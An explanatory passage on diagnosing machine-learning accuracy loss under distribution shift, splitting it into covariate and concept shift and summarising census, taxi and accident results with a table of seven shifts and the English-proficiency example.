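With labelled examples from both populations, an analyst can divide a loss of accuracy into a part due to covariate shift and a part due to concept shift. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) describes a method that uses a third, shared distribution of inputs, proportional to

p_train(x) p_target(x) / [p_train(x) + p_target(x)],

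which is large only where both populations have many examples. The model's error changes in three steps. The first moves from the training inputs to the shared inputs and keeps the training population's labels. The second keeps the shared inputs and switches to the target population's labels. The third moves to the target inputs. The first and third steps measure covariate shift, and the second measures concept shift. In the two hidden groups, a model that always answers +1 goes from an error of 0.50 to 0.26, and the whole change occurs in the second step.

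Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied this method to American census data and to records of taxi rides and road accidents. They found 169 pairs of populations in which a model trained on one lost more than 8 points of accuracy on the other. Concept shift accounted for over half of the loss in 87% of these pairs (their introduction gives 80%). The table shows seven cases they studied in detail. Its last column gives R² between accuracy on the training population and accuracy on the target population, over 22 learning algorithms with 200 settings each.

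| Prediction and shift | Loss of accuracy (points) | Share due to concept shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi ride time, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accident severity, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
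| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues created the last shift by changing the mix of ages. In the two cases where covariate shift dominates, the models that do best on the training population also tend to do best on the target. In the others, accuracy on the training population is a poor guide for choosing a model. This fits the results of Amoukou and colleagues. On census data from other states and years, their weights helped much less than labelled target data did.

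The high share of concept shift may be specific to tables. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes concept shift in tables to missing variables and hidden confounders. It contrasts tables with photographs, where people label different images consistently and covariate shift is more common. Liu and colleagues make an exception for images with severe labelling noise. Their data come only from economics and transport, so the 87% can't be assumed to hold in other fields, such as medicine.

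The split also depends on which columns the table has. For the move from California to Puerto Rico, Liu and colleagues fitted one model to each population and found that the two models disagreed most on a group made up mainly of college graduates in business, management and education. Such jobs depend on communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish, so the researchers added a census column for English proficiency. This reduced the loss of accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1. Most of the apparent change in the relation between people and their incomes was therefore a difference in English proficiency, which the table had left out.

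Liu and colleagues found that the same column made no significant difference when the target was South Dakota, so each shift may need its own missing variable. When nobody can guess the variable, the alternative is to use labelled target data, and it matters which part of the target population they come from. Adding 250 examples from Puerto Rico to the Californian training data helped more when all 250 came from the group on which the two models disagreed than when they were a random sample.
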